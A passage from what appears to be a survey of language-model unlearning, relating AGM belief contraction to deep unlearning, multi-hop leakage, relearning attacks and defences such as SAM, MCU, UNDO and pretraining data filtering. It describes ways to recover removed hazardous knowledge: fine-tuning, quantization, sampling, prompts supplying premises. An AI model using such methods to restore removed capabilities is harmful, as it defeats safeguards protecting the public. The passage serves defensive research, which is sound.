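Here t stands for "Ana is Cleo's grandmother", m for "Ana is Dan's mother" and f for "Dan is Cleo's father". If the developer removes only t, m and f still imply it, so the developer also has to remove m or f. The minimal sets of facts to remove are therefore {t, m} and {t, f}. A set is minimal if removing only part of it would leave t derivable.

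Suppose the model also knows that Dan is Finn's father (g), that Finn is Cleo's brother (s), and that siblings in this family have the same parents. Removing t and f is no longer enough, because g and s together imply f. The minimal sets to remove are now {t, m}, {t, f, g} and {t, f, s}.

More generally, suppose the target has d derivations, each with k premises, and no two share a premise. The developer must remove one premise from each derivation, so there are k^d minimal sets, each containing d facts besides the target. Ten derivations with two premises each give 1,024 sets. Shared premises lower the number. The two derivations in the family example have two and three premises, and would give six minimal sets if they did not both use m.

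Logic does not determine which minimal set to remove, just as AGM leaves the choice among remainders to the agent. The two choices are the same, because the facts left after removing a minimal set form a maximal set that does not imply t, which is a remainder of the belief base. If the developer removes {t, m}, the model loses Ana's tie to her son, while if the developer removes {t, f, g}, it loses Dan's ties to both of his children.

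### Deep unlearning

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, turn this into a test. Let K be the facts that a model knew, U the facts that an unlearning method removed from it, and R a list of rules. Write Ω(A, R) for everything that the rules derive from a set of facts A, including A itself. The method deeply unlearns a fact k if

k ∉ Ω(K∖U, R).

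Ω is a limited version of Cn. It contains new facts about who is related to whom, but no by-products such as "if t, then m". The test therefore keeps the part of Closure that matters for leaks and leaves out the conditionals that make Recovery hold on belief sets.

Wu and colleagues invented 100 people, with 400 facts about their family relationships and 300 about their birth years, birthplaces and jobs. They added 48 rules, one of which implies that if Xavier is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband, then Wyatt is Camila's child. They fine-tuned four language models on the facts and had each model unlearn 55 of the family relationships, one at a time.

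They score a method by comparing what it removed with the minimal set M that it came closest to removing in full:

recall = |U ∩ M| / |M|, for the M that makes this largest, and

accuracy = the share of the facts outside M that the model still knows.

Finding the best M exactly can take too much computation, so their algorithm generates many minimal sets at random. It starts with the target and finds every way to derive it from the rules. From each derivation that is still intact, it removes one premise at random and treats that premise as a new target. Finally, it puts back every fact that can return without making the original target derivable again. For more than half of the facts, repeated runs found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets. Removing a single fact could require removing more than ten.

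The four unlearning methods were gradient ascent, NPO, task vectors and a version of the method behind Who's Harry Potter. The task vectors method fine-tunes a copy of the model until it overfits to the target, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. The version of the Who's Harry Potter method lowers the probability of tokens favoured by an overfitted copy. The table shows the average accuracy that each method kept once its recall reached at least 0.8.

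| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vectors | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

Forgetting one relationship, even with the best method, also erased 23% of the facts that should have been kept. Gradient ascent did little other damage when it was used only to remove the target itself. Breaking the derivations caused most of the damage, especially to other family relationships. With gradient ascent on the two Llama models, accuracy stayed above 0.8 for biographical facts but dropped to about 0.6 for family facts.

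A recall of 0.8 is also a lenient standard. In Ana's family, a method that removed only t and f would have a recall of 2/3, and t would still follow from the rest. The target still follows at any recall below 1, because a set of removals that blocks every derivation must contain at least one whole minimal set. So some of the models behind these figures may have lost a quarter of their other knowledge without losing the target. However, the random search may miss the minimal set that a method removed, which would make the method's recall look too low.

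This experiment shows whether the premises survive, but not whether the model can combine them. Wu and colleagues asked the model about each fact separately, then applied the rules to its answers. That is the right test if the concern is that a user could collect answers and combine them. To test what a model derives by itself, researchers have to ask it questions that take more than one step.

### Questions that take more than one step

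Several groups now write such questions, which they call multi-hop. Shah, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Unlearning Mirage*, report that asking multi-hop questions, or just using another name for the same person, can recover information that a model had supposedly forgotten. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* uses multi-hop questions of a kind absent from the training data to check whether a model has forgotten too little. In a multi-hop question, the answer to one step is used in the next, unlike in BLUR's paired questions, which put two unrelated facts side by side.

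Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the widest comparison in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*. They took facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books, and had GPT-4o combine them into questions that never mention the forgotten fact. For example, if a model has to forget that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, the question might be "On which continent did Louis Joseph hold citizenship?" Other language models then checked that each question broke down into the intended steps and had only one right answer.

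The questions follow six patterns of inference. Chains, like the one about Louis Joseph, are the pattern that earlier benchmarks mostly used. An elimination question gives several possibilities and rules out all but one. Another pattern works backwards: if A would imply B, and B is false, then A is false. For each pattern, Qian and colleagues compute

forget quality = 1 − (accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model).

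A score of 100% means that the model gets nothing right any more, and a negative score means that it does better than before unlearning. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four kinds of question:

| Method | Direct | Chain | Elimination | Working backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0% | 82.8% | 33.3% | 88.6% |
| NPO | 71.9% | 60.6% | 31.4% | 26.8% |
| Task vectors | 59.0% | 63.5% | 34.9% | 27.6% |
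| RMU | 22.0% | 33.0% | 81.3% | 10.6% |
| PALU, which acts on the first tokens of an answer | 21.0% | 11.3% | 78.6% | 14.6% |
| Attention shifting, which weakens attention to key words | 5.8% | −16.3% | 71.0% | −43.9% |

A method's score on direct questions poorly predicts its score on indirect ones. After unlearning with NPO, the model seemed to have forgotten most of the facts when asked directly, but it could recover them by elimination or by working backwards.

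In general, however, chains did not leak more than direct questions. Qian and colleagues tested the six methods on this model and on two larger ones, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Forget quality was lower for chains than for direct questions in 10 of the 18 combinations of method and model, and higher in 8. Elimination more consistently lowered forget quality for gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors, doing so in eight of nine cases and leaving it the same in the other.

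They also tried to recover the knowledge without fine-tuning, by sampling tokens instead of always taking the most probable one, by repeating key words from the question, and by storing the weights at lower precision. In 40 of 54 comparisons, these attacks recovered a larger share of the multi-hop answers than of the direct ones. After gradient ascent on the Llama model, lower precision alone restored 85.7% of the direct answers and 88.5% of the multi-hop ones. Qian and colleagues conclude that unlearning mainly blocks direct access to a fact and has little effect on the underlying network of related knowledge.

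This conclusion is plausible, but a model could answer some multi-hop questions without the forgotten fact. It could guess that somebody called Louis Joseph was a citizen of a European country without knowing which one. Elimination also leaves fewer possible answers to guess from. These scores compare the unlearned model only with the original, not with a model retrained without the fact, so they don't show how many questions can be answered without it.

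Conversely, a method can do well on multi-hop questions by damaging the model's ability to reason, even if every premise is still in the weights. On the Wikidata facts, PALU halved the Llama model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a test of reasoning. Such a model is less able to make the inference itself, but a user who can extract the two facts separately can still combine them.

### Premises without conclusions

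Models also fail to draw conclusions when no one is trying to make them forget anything. The small model that Hase and colleagues edited accepted a new fact but almost never changed the answers that depended on it.

*AGM-Bench* (2026) tests something similar in larger models, and describes itself as the first benchmark based on AGM. It gives seven language models 2,400 invented reasoning scenarios in which new information may contradict what came before. It covers revision rather than contraction, so its postulates differ from the six in the earlier table. Success, for example, requires the model to accept the new sentence. All seven models met Success and Consistency at high rates, but they systematically violated Inclusion and Preservation, which protects beliefs that the new information does not affect. Over successive revisions, they kept information they should have retracted and dropped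 beliefs that were still sound. Two models trained to reason, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better at a single revision but deteriorated faster over a series.

These tests measure revision within a prompt and leave the weights unchanged, so the results are not evidence about unlearning. The benchmark also leaves out Closure and Recovery. Its two reasoning models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, if models lose track of which statements depend on which when all the information is in the prompt, there is little reason to expect the facts in their weights to be closed under inference.

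Closure may in any case be the wrong demand on an agent that believes things to a degree. If several premises together imply a conclusion, the rules of probability only require that

P(conclusion) ≥ 1 − (the sum of 1 − P(premise) over all the premises).

Suppose an agent gives probability 0.95 to "Ana is Dan's parent" and to "Dan is Cleo's parent", and we count anything at 0.95 or above as a belief. The agent believes both premises, but the probability it gives to Ana being Cleo's grandmother may be as low as 0.90. If so, the agent doesn't believe the conclusion and violates Closure without making any mistake. With six premises at 0.95, the minimum falls to 0.70. A fairer test of a language model would check whether its probability for the conclusion is at least the minimum implied by its probabilities for the premises. A model that gives each parent link 0.95 and the conclusion 0.1 fails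 this test by a wide margin.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* represents related facts as a graph and gives each fact a confidence score, because a forgotten fact may persist through others that correlate with it.

### Networks that do have belief sets

Closure holds for the binary networks that Aravanis studies, whatever their weights. The belief set of such a network consists of the sentences that are true under every input for which it outputs 1. Anything that follows from these sentences is also true under those inputs, so it is in the belief set too.

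This makes it possible to follow training as a series of belief sets. His small example has three inputs, x, y and z. The network began by believing only logical truths, then came to believe x∨y∨z, then x∨y, and finally the "at least two" rule. He first described such steps with full meet operations, which discard the agent's ranking of possibilities after every change and so violate Darwiche and Pearl's postulates for repeated revision. In the newer article he replaces them with two operations that respect the ranking. One of them, lexicographic revision by p, makes every case in which p is true more plausible than every case in which it is false, and otherwise leaves the order unchanged.

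The basic sentences in Aravanis's scheme describe a network's inputs. He also trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones in images of 100 black or white pixels, and its belief set consists of statements about which pixels are on. A computer can turn any text into a string of bits, so the scheme could be applied to a language model too, but the belief set would then consist of statements about the bits in its prompts. "Is Ana Dan's mother?" and "Is Ana Cleo's grandmother?" would be two different inputs, and nothing in the scheme connects the answers to them. The model could affirm that Ana is Dan's mother and that Dan is Cleo's parent, deny that Ana is Cleo's grandmother, and still have a closed belief set about bits.

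His scheme also works with a finite number of basic sentences. Closed belief sets are harder to handle in richer languages. *Effective AGM Belief Contraction* (Klumpp and Ribeiro, 2024) shows that, for a wide class of logics, some belief sets have no finite description. Suppose an agent can have a belief about each of infinitely many future days on which Cleo might swim. Every collection of days gives a different belief set, and there are more collections than finite descriptions. A network has a finite number of weights, so it could not represent all these belief sets.

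Klumpp and Ribeiro also prove that any logic with infinitely many sentences that differ in meaning has infinitely many AGM contractions that no computer program can carry out. Restricting which belief sets the agent may have does not help. For a logic about events over time, however, they find a large class of contractions that a program can carry out. The problem matters little for unlearning, because a developer usually cares about a short list of facts and a few ways of deriving them. Wu and colleagues' 48 rules would already be enough for most requests.

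### Commitments and norms

Levi reads K as a set of commitments, which avoids the objection that nobody draws every conclusion. Someone who affirms both parent links is committed to the conclusion that Ana is Cleo's grandmother. If she fails to draw it, she falls short of her commitments, but this is not a counterexample to Closure.

On this reading, a developer who wants a model to unlearn a fact would have to end the model's commitment to it. Suppressing the fact would not do that while the model keeps the premises that imply it. The reading supports deep unlearning as a test, since Wu and colleagues count what follows from a model's answers whether or not the model has worked it out. But only certain kinds of agent can have commitments, and a language model may not be one.

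Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask in *Are Language Models Rational?* whether norms of coherence apply to language models at all. They distinguish a person with contradictory beliefs, who is irrational because she ought to be consistent, from a toaster, which is arational because no such standard applies to it.

Hofweber and colleagues' answer depends on how developers trained the model. A false belief is defective in a way that imagining something false is not. If a model has only learned to predict text, its internal states succeed when they help it predict, even if the text is false. By this argument, such a model has no beliefs, even if its states represent the world. It also has no reason to be coherent, because the text it learned from contradicts itself. Fine-tuning can change this if it rewards true answers, since truth then becomes part of what the model's states are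 for. Hofweber and colleagues concede that human raters may reward only what they think is true.

To measure how strongly a model believes a sentence p, they consider its possible answers to "Is it the case that p?" Let A be the total probability of answers that assent, such as "yes" or "indeed", and D that of answers that dissent. The model's credence in p is

cr(p) = A / (A + D).

The ratio leaves out evasive answers, so training a model to refuse need not lower its credence. Suppose a developer has trained a model to decline questions about Ana, and it does so 98% of the time. If it says "yes" 1.5% of the time and "no" 0.5% of the time, its credence is still 0.75. The measure can miss other kinds of suppression, because it depends only on the model's answers. A method that makes the model say "no" would lower the credence even if the weights still encoded the fact.

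For a model that aims at truth, Hofweber and colleagues adopt an argument by the philosopher James Joyce that credences should obey the rules of probability. It scores credences by their squared distance from the truth, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false, and lower is better. Take a model with a credence of 0.9 that both parent links are right, and of 0.1 that Ana is Cleo's grandmother. There are three possible cases:

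| Are both links right? | Is Ana Cleo's grandmother? | Score with credences 0.9 and 0.1 | Score with credences 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| No | Yes | 1.62 | 0.50 |
| No | No | 0.82 | 0.50 |

The model would be closer to the truth in every case if it gave both claims a probability of 0.5. Joyce proved that for any credences that break the rules of probability, some alternative is more accurate whatever the facts are. A developer who suppresses a conclusion and keeps its premises therefore makes the model less accurate than it could be, whether or not Ana is Cleo's grandmother.

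Hofweber and colleagues do not think that norms for changing beliefs apply to today's models in the same way. Developers edit or fine-tune a model from outside, and the model is not responding to evidence. But Hofweber and colleagues argue that the model ought to be coherent afterwards, however its beliefs were changed. If they are right, there is more reason to hold an unlearned model to Closure than to Inclusion, Vacuity or Recovery, because Closure concerns only the resulting beliefs, whereas the other three compare the beliefs before and after.

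It is hard to tell whether a model meets these norms. If its answers are inconsistent, it may be reasoning badly, or it may be reproducing inconsistencies in its training text, as it was trained to do in pretraining. Hofweber and colleagues suggest training models on text with a known degree of incoherence to distinguish these two explanations.

### What deletion leaves behind

This holds however a model came to lack a fact. A model retrained without the documents stating that Ana is Cleo's grandmother could still infer that she is, just as it could infer her birth month from Carla's. This is why Bogen and colleagues warn that deleting data does not stop a model from generating what it can infer. Models are useful in part because they generalise beyond their training data, and they can also do so about facts that someone has asked to have deleted. A model might even use what it has learned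 about other phone numbers to produce one that its developers had deleted.

One could delete more, but it is unclear where to stop. Bogen and colleagues use the example of Spiderman. If a developer deletes every copyrighted picture of him that she can find, the model may still learn his appearance from photographs of people in Halloween costumes. If she deletes everything to do with comic books, spiders, and the colours red and blue, the model will probably not draw Spiderman, but it will also lose a great deal that nobody wanted to remove. The minimal sets in Wu and colleagues' experiment are an attempt to find the smallest deletion that is enough, and the researchers could construct them only because they had written down all the facts and rules themselves.

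Even a complete set of deletions blocks only inferences from the model's own knowledge. Bogen and colleagues cite earlier work on "ununlearning", in which a user reintroduces forgotten knowledge in the prompt. The user does not have to supply the forgotten fact itself. If the developer has removed t and m, the model no longer connects Ana to Cleo. But a neighbour who knows that Ana is Dan's mother can say so in the prompt and ask who Ana's grandchildren are. The model can answer because it still has Dan as Cleo's father.

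## Whether removal can succeed in weights: the Success postulate

When the neighbour writes in a prompt that Ana is Dan's mother, she adds a fact that the model lacked, and nobody would conclude that the fact had been in the model all along. AGM likewise distinguishes adding a belief from having kept it. Success requires that K÷p not imply p, unless p is a logical truth. It places no condition on (K÷p)+p, which contains p however thoroughly the agent gave it up. For a belief set, Success is a yes-or-no matter, because p either follows from the remaining sentences or does not.

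They are harder to separate in a network. Testers can learn what a network holds only by doing something to it, and the more they do, the harder it is to tell whether the network already held what they found or the test put it there.

### Why the answer comes in degrees

To find out whether a model holds "Ben was born in June", a tester has to run it on some input and interpret the output, so the answer depends on both the input and the interpretation. For example, after Hu and colleagues' relearning attack, a model unlearned with RMU seemed to lack the knowledge when it wrote its answers but not when it chose among four options.

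Even if a model's outputs match a retrained model's on every prompt and format a tester can think of, the two models' weights may still differ in what they hold. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* with three language models of 100 million parameters each. They trained one on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on both languages until the two hardly differed. Judged by its outputs on such text, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to copy the same outputs, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did.

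The same pattern appeared in models that were meant to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The copied model would pass a test that allows no training but fail one that allows a few hundred training steps.

The relearning test also has no obvious number of training steps at which to stop. A few steps on other people's birthdays can hardly teach a model Ben's, but ten thousand steps on text that states Ben's birthday will teach it to any model that can learn. If Success required that no amount of training could teach the model the fact, every useful model would fail, including one that had never seen it. But a model that suppresses the fact would pass if Success required only that it not answer a direct question.

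### Success against a stated attack

A workable version has to state what the tester may do. Let S be the relearn set and B the budget, which covers the number of training steps and the settings she may try. Write best(M) for the highest accuracy on the forgotten facts that she can reach from model M with S and B, where doing no training at all also counts as an attempt. With M_U for the unlearned model and M_R for the retrained one, unlearning succeeds against S and B, within a margin m, if

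|best(M_U) − best(M_R)| ≤ m.

No source states Success in this form. It is an inference from the AGM postulate and the relearning gap, and it makes the budget and margin explicit. The absolute-value bars make the condition two-sided, because a model also reveals something if it resists a particular answer more than a retrained model does.

If S contains Ben's birthday, both models will eventually learn it and the difference between them will disappear. If the unlearned model needs 5 steps to learn it and the retrained model needs 50, a tester will see a large difference with a budget of 20 steps and none with a budget of 100. An unlearned model can therefore pass with a large budget and fail with a small one, so testers should report results for a range of budgets.

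A model that can learn can always relearn a removed fact. In AGM terms, relearning is expansion, and it counts against Success only if the unlearned model needs less help to learn the fact than a model that never held it.

The right fine-tuning budget for the relearning test depends on the threat. A company that sells fine-tuning can cap the number of examples per customer, so its model needs to pass the test only up to that cap. A developer who publishes the weights can't limit how many examples others use.

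### Flattening the loss around the unlearned weights

Relearning attacks often need only a small change to the weights. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, a paper from that year's ICML, try to make small changes useless to the attacker. Write θ for the weights, ℓ_f for the unlearning loss on the forget set and ℓ_r for the training loss on the retain set. An ordinary method minimises ℓ_f(θ) + λ · ℓ_r(θ), where λ sets how much the retain set counts. Theirs minimises

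(max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of ℓ_f(θ + δ)) + λ · ℓ_r(θ).

Here δ is the attacker's change to the weights and ρ is the greatest length it may have. To solve this approximately, they use sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which other researchers had developed to help models generalise. Each step computes the gradient g of ℓ_f and moves the weights a distance ρ along it, which is the quickest way to undo the unlearning. It then computes the gradient again at this worse point and uses it to update the weights it started from. For small ρ, this comes close to minimising

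ℓ_f(θ) + ρ‖g‖

on the forget set. The added term penalises steepness, so the loss ends up nearly flat around the final weights and a short step gains the attacker little.

SAM was tested on Zephyr-7B with WMDP's biosecurity questions. The attacker fine-tuned the unlearned model on 20 to 60 random examples from the forget set for one pass, or on 20 examples for up to three passes. The table gives the model's accuracy on the questions; random guessing would get 25% right.

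| Method | Before the attack | 20 examples, one pass | 20 examples, three passes | 60 examples, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% |
| NPO with SAM | 26% | 30% | 41% | 55% |
| Gradient difference | 27% | 55% | 64% | 64% |
| Gradient difference with SAM | 28% | 35% | 47% | 56% |
| RMU | 34% | 61% | 64% | 64% |
| RMU with SAM | 34% | 58% | 59% | 60% |

SAM nearly stops the weakest attack on NPO, but training on 60 examples still restores most of what the model had lost. Fan and colleagues did not attack a retrained model for comparison, but a model that had never learned the subject would be unlikely to reach 55% after one pass over 60 examples. NPO with SAM therefore probably fails against 60 examples for any reasonable margin.

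SAM helps RMU least. The paper attributes this to RMU changing only three layers, while the attacker can change all of them. Applying the perturbation δ to the first seven layers instead of just those three made RMU somewhat more robust.

They also tried four other ways of smoothing the loss, including averaging it over random changes to the weights and averaging the weights from successive stages of unlearning. All four helped against relearning, but none did better than SAM in any of the attacks on NPO. SAM also protected against adversarial prompts, which had noticeably weakened the unlearning when NPO was used alone.

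In an experiment on the Harry Potter books, raising ρ from 0.01 to 0.1 to protect a wider region did not fix SAM's weakness. Relearning still brought back much of the forgotten text, and the model's score on retained knowledge fell from 35.5 to 23.9.

Longer attacks undo more of SAM's protection. Lee and colleagues found that this protection deteriorated significantly by 500 steps in their language and arithmetic experiments. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) tests NPO with SAM on Llama-3.1-8B, using Deeb and Roger's attack with up to 100 passes through the relearn set. Accuracy on held-out cybersecurity questions rose from 27.7% to 57.7%, about the same as the original model's 57.6%.

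### Changing what relearning restores slowly

The same paper offers an explanation of why relearning works so quickly. As a model processes the forget set, its internal representations vary a lot along a few directions and only slightly along the rest. Principal component analysis finds these directions and ranks them by the amount of variation. The researchers found that gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and other methods mostly change representations along the dominant directions, and that relearning often reverses more than 90% of that change. It reverses much less of the change along the minor directions.

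They derive an approximate rule from a simplified model of training. After T steps of relearning, the share of the change reversed along a direction with variance σ² is about

1 − exp(−c · σ² · T),

where c is a positive constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time relearning has reversed 90% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 2% along the other, and would need 100 times as many steps to reach 90% there.

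The researchers think that dominant directions carry what many texts share, such as subject and syntax, so training on any similar text pushes the model back along them. Minor directions carry what is particular to each text, and other texts give little information about that. This would help explain why fine-tuning on questions about other authors restored forgotten names in Yoon and colleagues' experiment.

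Their remedy, minor component unlearning (MCU), subtracts from each representation the part that lies along the average representation and the most dominant directions, and applies the unlearning loss only to what remains. They combined it with two existing techniques. MLP Breaking trains the feed-forward block in each layer to produce outputs at right angles to its original ones. CIR ("collapse of irrelevant representations") removes common directions from the gradient before each update.

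The attack on the unlearned Llama-3.1-8B again followed Deeb and Roger's design, with up to 100 passes on the WMDP questions and 30 on the Years dataset. The researchers reported the peak score, smoothed over several passes. Each cell in the table gives the score on held-out facts before and after the attack, where the score is the average probability the model gave to the right answer.

| Method | Cybersecurity | Biosecurity | Years |
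|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| NPO | 23.9% → 57.1% | 25.9% → 66.7% | 27.9% → 63.4% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |
| MLP Breaking, CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking, CIR, SAM | 26.2% → 28.5% | 25.9% → 31.4% | 26.6% → 36.9% |
| MLP Breaking, CIR, MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

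The last row is striking because the model also kept nearly all its general knowledge (64.7% on MMLU after the cybersecurity unlearning, against 65.1% before). But most of the protection comes from CIR. Without CIR, MCU lowered the post-attack score only from 55.8% to 52.0% on cybersecurity and from 58.8% to 57.5% on biosecurity. SAM does little for NPO, but it beats MCU on cybersecurity when both build on CIR.

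To check that the dominant directions in particular mattered, the researchers instead removed the same number of middling or random directions. The cybersecurity score after the attack was then about 37%, no better than with CIR alone. This result is stronger evidence for their explanation than the theory is, because the theory treats the network's outputs as if they changed in proportion to its weights.

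It is unclear whether the method meets the graded version of Success, because the researchers report how far each model's score rose during the attack but did not run the same attack on a retrained model. The score of 31.6% may come entirely from fresh learning and practice with the format. In Deeb and Roger's test on invented birthdays, a model with no earlier training on any of the people scored up to 31.2%. If a retrained model would score about the same here, the method passes, given an allowed margin of a point or two.

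The numbers are also imprecise. The two WMDP subsets have 203 and 144 questions, so the held-out fifths contain about 41 and 29, and a difference of a few points could be due to chance. The researchers chose how many directions to remove partly by how well the model then resisted this same attack. They removed eight for biosecurity, but when they removed two, the score after the attack was 36.7%, worse than without MCU.

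### Distance from the original and delay in relearning

Siddiqui and colleagues look at the weights themselves. Their experiments on forgotten aeroplanes included a retrained network, so they could see which unlearned networks came close to it after fine-tuning. Two measurements predicted resistance to relearning. One is the distance between the original and unlearned weights, the square root of the summed squared differences. The other is linear mode connectivity, which concerns the networks on the straight line between them:

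θ(t) = (1 − t) · θ₀ + t · θ_U, for t from 0 to 1.

θ₀ denotes the original network's weights and θ_U the unlearned network's. The two networks are linearly connected if the loss stays low all along the straight line between their weights. An unlearned network that is close to the original, with no high-loss barrier between them, can presumably be returned to it easily. The new methods therefore regularise unlearning in weight space by adding a condition on where the weights end up. After ten passes through retained pictures, these methods left smaller gaps than SCRUB.

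Distance and connectivity can't define removal, however. If someone renumbers the neurons in a hidden layer and moves their connections along with them, the network computes exactly what it did before. Its weights are now far from the original, and the straight line between the two probably crosses high loss, but the network has forgotten nothing and relearns just as fast. A developer could therefore meet a regulator's minimum distance without removing anything. The measurements are still useful clues about methods that were not designed to manipulate them.

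Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, measure relearning over time. They fine-tune a model on the forget set and add up its remaining error at every step:

delay = sum over steps t = 0 to K of (error after t steps − lowest achievable error).

A model that relearns quickly has a short delay. If the error is the share of wrong answers, the retrained model's delay minus the unlearned model's delay equals the unlearned model's accuracy minus the retrained model's accuracy, summed over all steps. Comparing the two delays therefore combines the results for a whole range of budgets. The comparison assumes an attacker who already has the forget set, so it measures how fast a model relearns the data, not whether it can produce facts that the attacker lacks.

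For gradient descent on a convex loss, which has a single valley, they prove that the delay is at most

(λ_max / λ_min) · (current loss on the forget set − lowest achievable loss).

The first factor is the ratio of the steepest curvature to the shallowest, and a high ratio makes gradient descent slow. The method tries to increase both factors by raising the loss with gradient ascent and mixing a little random noise into the weights at every step, on the theory that untrained weights have a higher ratio. It also trains on the retain set to preserve the model's other abilities.

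The proof gives the method only loose support, because raising an upper limit on the delay does not guarantee a longer delay, and the loss of a deep network is not convex. The experimental results are mixed. Tran and Woo had a ResNet-50 image classifier forget a random 30% of the TinyImageNet pictures. The retrained network recognised 47.0% of them, the version of their method that adds noise without gradient ascent 50.8%, and SCRUB 64.2%. Their methods generally combined a long delay with a close match to the retrained network. SalUn, another method, also produced a long delay but damaged the network, which recognised only 57% of the retained training pictures. A long delay may therefore reflect damage rather than forgetting, so the aim should be to match the retrained network's delay, not to maximise it.

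The attacker's choice of training algorithm can also reverse the result. Tran and Woo trained the image generator Stable Diffusion to forget how to produce nudity, then measured how quickly it relearned with Adam, a common optimizer, because gradient descent alone can't train this model. Adding noise and gradient ascent to the unlearning method SalUn halved the nudity score from 0.50 to 0.25, but the relearning delay fell from 530 to 507, so the model that seemed to have forgotten more relearned faster. They suggest that this is due to the behaviour of Adam, which an attacker would be free to use.

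### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh network

In Lee and colleagues' experiment, only the model that started from random weights resisted relearning. They built a method on this result. They first use ordinary unlearning to make a model suppress something, then train a new, randomly initialised network to copy that model's outputs on unlabelled text, a process called distillation. The new network can learn only from those outputs, so it does not acquire knowledge that the first model retains but does not express in them.

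Distillation worked with gradient difference, RMU and a method that makes the model's answers as uncertain as possible. The distilled models relearned Korean or multiplication much more slowly than the models they had copied, and some came close to a model trained only on the data to keep. The outcome depends on how well the first model suppresses what it should forget. In the arithmetic test, RMU left 62% accuracy on the problems to keep and 6.8% on those to forget, while the uncertainty method left 80% and 1.3%. RMU also gave a weaker result after distillation. If the first model overshoots and makes "June" less likely for Ben than any other month, the new network would presumably copy that clue too.

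Training a new network costs nearly as much as starting over. Lee and colleagues therefore also damage the old network only partly before repairing it, a procedure they call UNDO. The damaged weights are

(1 − α) · θ_s + α · β · N,

where θ_s is the weights of the suppressing model, N is random noise, β scales the noise, and α runs from 0 for no damage to 1 for complete replacement. Distillation then restores the abilities to keep. More damage gave more resistance and took longer to repair, in roughly equal proportion for Korean. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% of the computation, and someone had to label only 0.01% of the training data as wanted or unwanted.

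These experiments come closest to meeting the graded version of Success. They include a retrained model and a stated budget of 500 steps, and they count the result from the most damaging of several learning rates. The relearn set consists of Korean text or multiplication problems, so all the models learn something from it, and the retrained model shows how much.

The results are weaker on WMDP, a more realistic task. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO with α = 0.25 to Gemma-2-2B, a model they had not trained themselves. The model became more resistant to seven kinds of relearning attack, but its MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and other robust methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they did too little distillation, since they used text amounting to only 0.015% of the original training corpus. That is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that more distillation would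 be enough.

### Filtering the pretraining data

Developers can also keep a model from ever learning the material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their filter first flags documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist and keeps the rest, more than 90% of the data, without further checks. A small classifier can then check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones to the training data. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 high-end graphics processors and used less than 1% as much computation as training.

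Their stricter version removed every flagged document, 8.4% of those in the main stage of training. They deliberately filtered too much, but saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models withstood fine-tuning on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The safeguards they added to an ordinary model after training, such as Circuit Breaking, withstood less than a tenth as much.

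A filtered model is close to what the graded version of Success calls the retrained model, so it serves as the standard for judging unlearned models. It is also the control that WMDP experiments usually lack. An attacker who trains a model on 300 million tokens about a subject is partly teaching the model that subject, and the filtered models show how slowly it is learned this way. The other safeguards failed much faster, which suggests that the models they protected still held the knowledge.

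Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't help with a model that already exists or a deletion request that arrives the following year. Developers also have to know what to leave out, which is easier for pathogens than for Ben. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt or that it finds through a search tool. Circuit Breaking gave some protection against this, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining it with filtering. But none of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then put the information in the prompt.

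### Who chose the attacks

The scores for MCU, Siddiqui and colleagues' regularisation, Tran and Woo's method, UNDO and the filtered models all come from attacks chosen by each defence's own designers. Only SAM was later tested by other researchers. It looked effective against 20 examples but failed when they trained for longer, which is a reason for caution about the other scores. Designers have to choose their tests without knowing what an attacker will try, but the attacker may already know the defence when choosing an attack.

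The MCU researchers went further than some other designers by testing an attack aimed at their own method. The attack trains the unlearned model's internal activations to match the original model's on the relearn set. After unlearning by gradient ascent, it restored the held-out cybersecurity score to 58.6%. With MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU, the score rose only from 25.8% to 28.7%. This result is encouraging, but the attack was not the hardest test on cybersecurity, where ordinary fine-tuning undid more of the unlearning. The attack also requires the original model, and anyone who had that would not need to attack the unlearned one. The researchers did not test jailbreaks or quantization, and they warn developers against treating robust unlearning as a complete guarantee.

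### Whether cheap edits can do more than suppress

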